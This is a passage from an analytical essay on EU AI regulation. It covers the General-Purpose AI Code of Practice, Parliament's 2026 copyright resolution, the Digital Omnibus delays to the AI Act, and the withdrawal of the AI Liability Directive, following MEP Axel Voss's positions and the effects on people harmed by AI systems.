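The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties of general-purpose model providers began to apply. It has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a form on which providers document their models. They have to give the AI Office information from the form only when the office asks for it and states the legal basis for the request. In the copyright chapter, signatories promise to respect paywalls and keep their web crawlers away from known piracy sites.

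The safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories must set out what level of risk they accept, how they keep the model below it, and when they expect future models to reach higher levels. They must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other possible risks, including those to fundamental rights, but they decide for themselves whether these are systemic for their model.

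This is a partial success for Voss and the other signatories. Providers can no longer ignore fundamental rights, and the manipulation category covers some threats to elections, but providers still largely decide for themselves how to treat discrimination. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Benifei said the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

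Even so, Benifei, Voss and three other members criticised the last round of changes in written questions to the Commission, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 9 July in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*. They objected to the "last-minute removal of key areas", such as public transparency, and to weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risks. They also wrote that the Commission had not consulted Parliament on these changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. Voss posted the letter on LinkedIn and said that the code still narrowed the Act and created legal uncertainty.

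Industry groups complained of the opposite. In a press release that Andrews quoted, Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, called the code too prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act. The two complaints concern different things, so criticism from both sides does not show that the code is balanced. A code could well demand too much detail about some risks and give too little attention to others.

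Removing public transparency could matter to victims. If a provider publishes its risk assessment, an injured person can see what the provider knew before deciding whether to sue. If only the AI Office sees the assessment, the injured person has to sue first and ask the court to order disclosure. A judge may also consult the code when deciding what a careful provider would have done, and the code would offer less support for a claim about a risk that the provider was free to classify as not systemic.

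Voss was asking for more regulation here after years of asking for less, but the two positions are more compatible than they seem. His complaints about red tape mostly concerned small European firms that build on other companies' models. Such a firm can comply more easily if the model's provider has already examined the risks and shared its findings, as Voss's 2022 opinion would have required.

### Copyright and the problem of proof

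Copyright was one of the gaps Voss had named in 2024. From June 2025 he was rapporteur for a parliamentary report on the use of protected works by generative AI. Parliament adopted it on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. His group supported him on copyright, unlike on liability, with 151 of the 163 EPP members who took part voting in favour. The plenary text was identical to the committee's version.

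Parliament's resolution addressed the large-scale use of protected works without permission or payment, according to Lacourt's *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI* (2026). Parliament found current copyright law insufficient for licensing works to AI developers and recommended an additional legal framework. Authors could refuse the use of their works in a standard machine-readable format, possibly through a register at the EU's intellectual property office. Providers would face stricter transparency duties and have to pay for the works they use, according to Table.Media's *AI and copyright* (2026).

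The transparency duties affect who has to prove what. A novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her books must normally show that it copied them. But only the company knows what was in the training data, and the model may never reproduce a passage long enough to prove copying. The patient with the late diagnosis has a similar problem. The AI Act already requires a summary of training content, but the summary might not mention individual books. If providers had to disclose more detail, the novelist would have less to prove by other means.

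Voss wanted looser rules for training on personal data and stricter ones for training on copyrighted works. This may seem inconsistent, but he could answer that he wanted developers to have access to both, and that authors, unlike most people whose data end up in a training set, make a living by selling what the developers take.

In *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026), COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, acknowledged that the committee had improved many parts of the report but found it incoherent and without a clear path forward. It objected in particular to the provisions on press publishers. The European Commission welcomed the resolution, which is not binding, in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026).

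### The 2026 changes to the AI Act

By 2026 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to delay and simplify parts of the Act, and Voss negotiated it for the EPP in the civil liberties committee. "Our goal is simple: fewer overlapping rules and lower costs for companies", he said before the committees voted on 18 March, according to the EPP Group's *Make it easier for EU companies to develop and use AI* (2026). The group wanted existing industry rules to apply to products that would otherwise fall under two sets of rules. Voss had already complained about overlapping laws in 2022 and in his ten points.

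The two committees approved their version by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council adopted the law on 29 June. The totals do not show how Voss voted in June, and his last known statement on the changes is from March.

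The main changes are these:

- The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.
- Machinery is no longer directly subject to the Act's high-risk rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to add safeguards for AI to the EU's separate law on machinery.
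- The Act now bans tools that create fake nude images of real people without their consent, and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material.

The delay achieves much of what Voss wanted from a suspension of fines, because it gives companies more time while standards and guidance are being prepared. It also has a firmer legal basis, since Parliament and the Council changed the dates in the law instead of asking authorities not to enforce it.

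Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the EU only gained time. She considers the requirements for high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real". Her criticism resembles Voss's in 2022, when he wanted fewer systems classified as high-risk, not just later deadlines.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, make the opposite objection. They describe a forklift truck whose AI system should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were to blame. They fear that workers will lack firm protection until the Commission writes the new safeguards, because until then manufacturers may follow the AI Act's standards but do not have to.

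The delay also affects compensation. A breach of the AI Act's high-risk requirements cannot trigger the new Product Liability Directive's presumption of a defect until those requirements apply, which for AI built into products is now a year later. The patient with the late diagnosis may lose little, because software that sorts scans is probably a medical device and already has to meet separate safety rules. The colleague hit by the forklift can still rely on the general rules for machinery, but these may not require the records needed to explain why the brake failed. A rejected job applicant, who has to sue for fault, cannot cite a breach of the Act's high-risk duties for events before December 2027.

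## The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive and Voss's campaign against it

Parliament put the AI Liability Directive on hold while it negotiated the AI Act. In July 2024, shortly before the Act entered into force, the Commission sent an updated proposal that followed the Act's wording and placed more responsibility on companies that deploy AI systems. Voss, still rapporteur, had to judge whether the directive was worth passing, since the new Product Liability Directive would cover software. He was concerned about overlaps but thought there were enough "loopholes" to justify going ahead, according to Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

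Industry disagreed. Kroet (2024) reported in *Incoming European Parliament to work on AI liability rules* that BSA, an association of software companies, saw a significant overlap with the product rules. The consumer organisation BEUC called the directive "the missing piece of the puzzle". Els Bruggeman of Euroconsumers, another consumer group, wanted far more than the Commission had offered. She thought consumers should only have to prove their damage and the involvement of an AI system. She doubted that they could prove fault even with access to the data and algorithms, because they would almost need an engineering degree to understand them.

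### The 2024 study and Voss's timetable

The legal affairs committee had asked for an independent check of the Commission's impact assessment. Hacker (2024), in *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, found that the Commission had not explored all the options and had cut short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially for strict liability. He recommended a regulation on liability for software in general, discussed combining fault-based and strict liability, and wanted the rules to cover general-purpose AI. These changes would have expanded a modest proposal about evidence into a much larger law, closer in ambition to Voss's 2020 draft.

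The study also identified potential problems if large language models such as ChatGPT fell outside the product rules. Even under the new Product Liability Directive, someone who loses a job offer because a chatbot invented a criminal record for them cannot claim the lost income.

Agence Europe's *Timetable for AI liability directive coming into focus* described the schedule that Voss's adviser Kai Zenner published on LinkedIn on 21 January 2025. Voss would consult interested groups for six weeks from 3 February and present a draft report on 4 June. The committee was to vote in January 2026 and the full Parliament in February.

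Voss was not yet committed to passing the directive. On 28 January he told the internal market committee that the directive could bring together 27 national liability laws without creating an administrative problem for companies. But if it added no value for businesses, consumers or member states, he said, "we will consider dropping it", as Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reported. In his consultation questionnaire, he also asked whether AI systems pose "unique legal challenges" that existing rules do not cover (Euronews, 2025).

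Other committee members had already decided their positions. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who was drafting the committee's opinion, rejected the proposal outright. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said current law would cover every known case. On the same day, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU joined other industry associations in asking for withdrawal (AmCham EU, *Industry calls for the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, 2025).

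Hahn's claim is hard to test. Czechia had also noted that no court cases demonstrated a need for the directive. But few victims will sue if they cannot get the evidence they need, so one would expect a lack of cases whether or not the law works.

### The announcement of 11 February 2025

Eight days after Voss's consultation opened, the Commission adopted its 2025 work programme and listed the directive for withdrawal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". It said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said some of the listed proposals had been stuck for years and the Commission seriously doubted they would progress in 2025. He also called the list an invitation to debate. The Commission could be persuaded to keep a proposal if Parliament and the Council promised extensive work on it, according to Kroet's *Don't drop AI liability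 mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*.

The Commission's reason for the withdrawal was premature with respect to Parliament, where members had paused the file on purpose and had not yet seen a draft report. It had a better basis in the Council. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) describes an opposition led by France, which stated in October 2024 that the proposal did "not seem justified" and might do more harm than good. Belgium, Czechia and Austria also had reservations. Even Croatia, the Netherlands and Sweden, which were more sympathetic, found the text too complex. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, wanted to continue but could not secure a majority by itself.

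### Twenty-seven national systems

Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake". He wrote on LinkedIn that "a fragmented patchwork of 27 different national legal systems" would now decide liability for AI (quoted in Coulter, 2025, *EU scraps proposed AI rules in wake of Paris summit*).

The directive would have removed only some of the differences between national laws. A Berlin start-up selling software in Germany and France to rank job applicants, for example, would still have needed legal advice in both countries. If a rejected applicant sued, a court in either country could have ordered the start-up to disclose its records. If the applicant proved a relevant fault, the court could also have presumed that the fault had influenced the ranking. But German or French law would still have decided most of what counts as fault, and whether the applicant could recover lost salary. Either country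 could also have kept rules that were better for victims.

Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen made a similar point to the legal affairs committee on 9 April. She said that member states implement a directive in different ways and that she preferred regulations, as reported in Kroet's *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules* (2025). This is a fair criticism of the proposal but a poor reason for having no EU law. The Commission could have proposed a regulation instead, which Voss had asked for in 2020 and Hacker had also recommended. Her other argument, that the EU should fully implement the AI Act before adding rules, is stronger because it would apply to a regulation as well.

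Some lawyers expect the national differences to matter less than Voss feared. Peter Craddock of the law firm Keller and Heckman told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that people who suffer discrimination by an AI system still have legal remedies. He said national rules vary, but usually without "massive differences in terms of outcome". A legal scholar whom Nannini cites expects the EU principle of effectiveness to influence national courts, particularly when a company has breached the AI Act. This principle bars national procedures that make it excessively difficult to enforce rights under EU law.

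Craddock's view is more convincing when both sides know the facts than when one side needs documents from the other. Nannini reports that Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania told the Council they had no comparable procedure for obtaining evidence at a preliminary stage. A patient in one of those countries might lose for lack of documents that a court elsewhere would have ordered the software company to hand over. The directive would have made a real difference in such cases, which is why governments argued about disclosure more than about any other part of it.

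### Small firms and large ones

Voss argued that legal uncertainty would suffocate European start-ups and benefit "only Big Tech". Nannini agrees, because a large company can pay for lawyers in every country and spread the cost over more sales. But his figures are weak support, because they come from research that found the GDPR, a single EU regulation, cut company profits by 8.1 per cent on average. The GDPR's costs may partly reflect the uneven interpretation that Voss complained of, but they also show that common rules can be expensive.

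Making claims easier to bring would also have affected small firms. The Berlin start-up would have faced the same presumption as a large American competitor, with less money to rebut it. Zenner responded to this problem in June 2025, arguing to the law firm Simmons & Simmons that large technology companies push risk down the supply chain, so small firms face a disproportionate share of the claims. He wanted to make everyone in the chain liable together, assume equal shares as a starting point, and ban unfair contract terms.

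For a small firm, these rules could be worth more than harmonisation. If a start-up had built its software on a large company's model, an injured applicant could sue either company, and a contract could not simply make the start-up pay the damages. But the Commission's 2022 proposal contained none of these rules. When the Commission withdrew it, small firms lost a chance to get such protection, provided that Voss could have persuaded Parliament and a reluctant Council to add it.

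Zenner also cited a parliamentary estimate that an overhaul of EU liability law could add as much as EUR 498.3 billion to the economy by 2030. The 2022 proposal was much too limited to be such an overhaul.

### Whether liability is a burden

The Commission presented its work programme as a way to cut red tape. Voss replied that the directive was an "ex post liability mechanism", meaning that, unlike the AI Act, it would apply only after an AI system had caused harm. Zenner added that it would not require companies to change how they design or produce AI systems. He conceded that companies would probably need insurance, but said that, according to the Commission, 85 per cent of products and services sold in the EU were already insured.

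The directive would have required no forms, audits or approvals, but companies prepare for lawsuits before anyone sues them. Because of the presumption against firms that failed to disclose evidence, a sensible firm would have kept better records from the start. It would also have had to pay any increase in its insurance premiums. Providers of high-risk systems would have had little extra work, because the AI Act already requires them to keep records.

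A liability rule can make people more careful only if it changes what they do before harm occurs. Voss would have done better to argue that the cost was modest and justified.

### Lobbying and American pressure

Voss told the IAPP that the explanation for the Commission's U-turn "likely lies in pressure from industry lobbyists". Companies had lobbied for the directive's withdrawal. AmCham EU had asked for it two weeks earlier, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association welcomed the decision.

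Other members suspected that American pressure was behind the withdrawal. The announcement coincided with the end of the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat, pointed out that the withdrawal came after Vance had met Commission President Ursula von der Leyen there. He asked for the Commission's documents and, when the Commission delayed, sued it at the EU's General Court in July. According to Digital Watch's *EU denies US influence over AI regulation rollback*, Virkkunen denied that American pressure had played a part and said the Commission wanted to make Europe more competitive by reducing bureaucracy.

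Despite the timing, Vance's speech is unlikely to have caused the decision, because the Commission prepares a work programme well before adopting it. Earlier pressure could have contributed. Nannini notes that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the directive, was still defending it in public on the day his colleagues decided to drop it. This suggests disagreement inside the Commission, but it doesn't show who won the argument or why. Resistance in the Council predated both the summit and the Trump administration. That resistance and the new enthusiasm for simplification are enough to explain the withdrawal, though lobbying may have helped produce both.

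### The EPP turns against the directive

In 2020 the EPP promoted Voss's liability rules in its press releases. On 18 February 2025, a week after the Commission announced the withdrawal, his German EPP colleague Andreas Schwab told the internal market committee that it should focus on the AI Act and return to liability in two years. The committee's group coordinators still decided that day to keep working on the directive, according to Kroet's *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules*.

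Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 24 February, in *AI companies see EU's Liability Directive losing support among EU lawmakers*, that the EPP's leaders had then asked members to rally against the directive. They did not want the group to contradict its own "simplification" agenda. In the internal market committee, the EPP called for an assessment before any new legislation and opposed the proposal together with the liberal Renew group and the right-wing Patriots.

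According to Nannini, Voss's LinkedIn post disappeared within 24 hours. Nannini assumes that the EPP's leaders had put pressure on Voss and cites Bertuzzi's reporting, but the pressure remains an allegation. Voss continued to criticise the withdrawal in public.

On 7 April he and Brando Benifei wrote to von der Leyen, Virkkunen and McGrath. They asked the Commission to include an updated directive in the digital simplification package it had announced for the end of the year, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. The package suited the request, since Voss had argued all along that one set of rules would be simpler than 27. Nannini reports that the two MEPs also said negotiators had removed key safeguards from the AI Act on the promise that the liability directive would cover them. If so, the Commission was withdrawing one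 half of a compromise after the other half had become law.

Two days later, at the hearing with Virkkunen, Voss accepted that simplification was a trend but said liability rules were "needed anyway to create a true digital single market". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, said he was "very puzzled" by the reasons for the withdrawal. Hahn supported the Commission and argued that product liability and national law gave consumers enough opportunities to claim.

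On 20 May the internal market committee adopted Złotowski's opinion by 32 votes to 15, as reported in Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The opinion called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose its rejection. It did not bind Voss's committee, but it greatly reduced the chance of the extensive work Šefčovič had requested.

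### A study that supported Voss only in part

In July 2025 Parliament published a second study that the legal affairs committee had requested. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, compared four options:

| Option | Bertolini's assessment |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the directive | National laws drift apart, and companies face more rules and more uncertainty |
| Keep it largely as proposed | Worse than withdrawal |
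| Add a specific fault-based rule for high-risk AI | Clearly better than either of these |
| Replace it with strict liability for high-risk AI, ideally in a regulation | Best |

Bertolini agreed with Voss on fragmentation. Germany already had a law on automated driving and Italy was considering a bill on AI, and he expected such differences between national laws to become harder to undo with time.

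But he thought the Commission's proposal would not have prevented this. Victims would have had to prove a great deal before the presumption of causation helped them. The proposal treated fault as the breach of a specific duty, which fits badly with areas such as medical malpractice, where judges assess how the doctor behaved. He expected courts to fall back on familiar national rules, especially strict liability, and largely ignore the directive. The EU would then have been as fragmented as without a law, and having a directive in place would have made it harder to pass a better one.

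The last step is the least certain, because the Commission's promised review of strict liability could also have led to a stronger law. Bertolini's criticism is still a serious problem for anyone who wanted to save the 2022 text unchanged, but less so for Voss, who had asked for an updated proposal.

Bertolini's preferred solution largely returns to the strict liability of Parliament's 2020 resolution, with a single operator liable to the victim. The patient whose scan the software ranked last would not have to prove that anyone had been careless, and so would not need the developer's test results. Most of the disclosure rules and presumptions that governments had argued about would become unnecessary.

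### Formal withdrawal and the decision not to sue

A week after the study appeared, the Commission confirmed the withdrawal. A spokesperson said the Commission had considered the objectors' views, according to Kroet's *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (2025). The withdrawal became official on 6 October, when the Commission published it in the EU's Official Journal.

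Parliament could still ask the Court of Justice to annul the decision. On 3 December the legal affairs committee voted 20 to 2, with one abstention, to recommend against doing so, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025). Voss attended, but his vote is not on record because the committee met behind closed doors and took no roll call on this question. Seven EPP members, including Voss, took part in a roll call on another matter in the same half hour. If the same seven voted on the lawsuit, at least four of them supported the recommendation, because only three committee members voted against it or abstained.

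Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* that solid opposition from the centre-right was the decisive reason Parliament would not challenge the withdrawal. Progressive members gave up the challenge because they did not want to harm their case in a similar lawsuit that Parliament was already pursuing. That lawsuit concerned the Commission's simultaneous withdrawal of a proposal on standard essential patents, which protect technology that a technical standard requires.

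Parliament had a stronger case on patents than on AI liability. It had adopted its position on patents in February 2024 but never adopted one on AI liability, and one of its own committees had called for the AI liability proposal to be rejected. The Commission could have cited the objections in the Council and the vote of 20 May to meet the standard set by the Court's 2015 ruling. The deadline for a lawsuit passed no later than the end of December 2025.

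The Commission had said in July that it would draw lessons from the negotiations, but Parliament's official timeline for the directive ends with the withdrawal and lists no successor. The 2026 changes to the AI Act did not give victims a right to compensation either.
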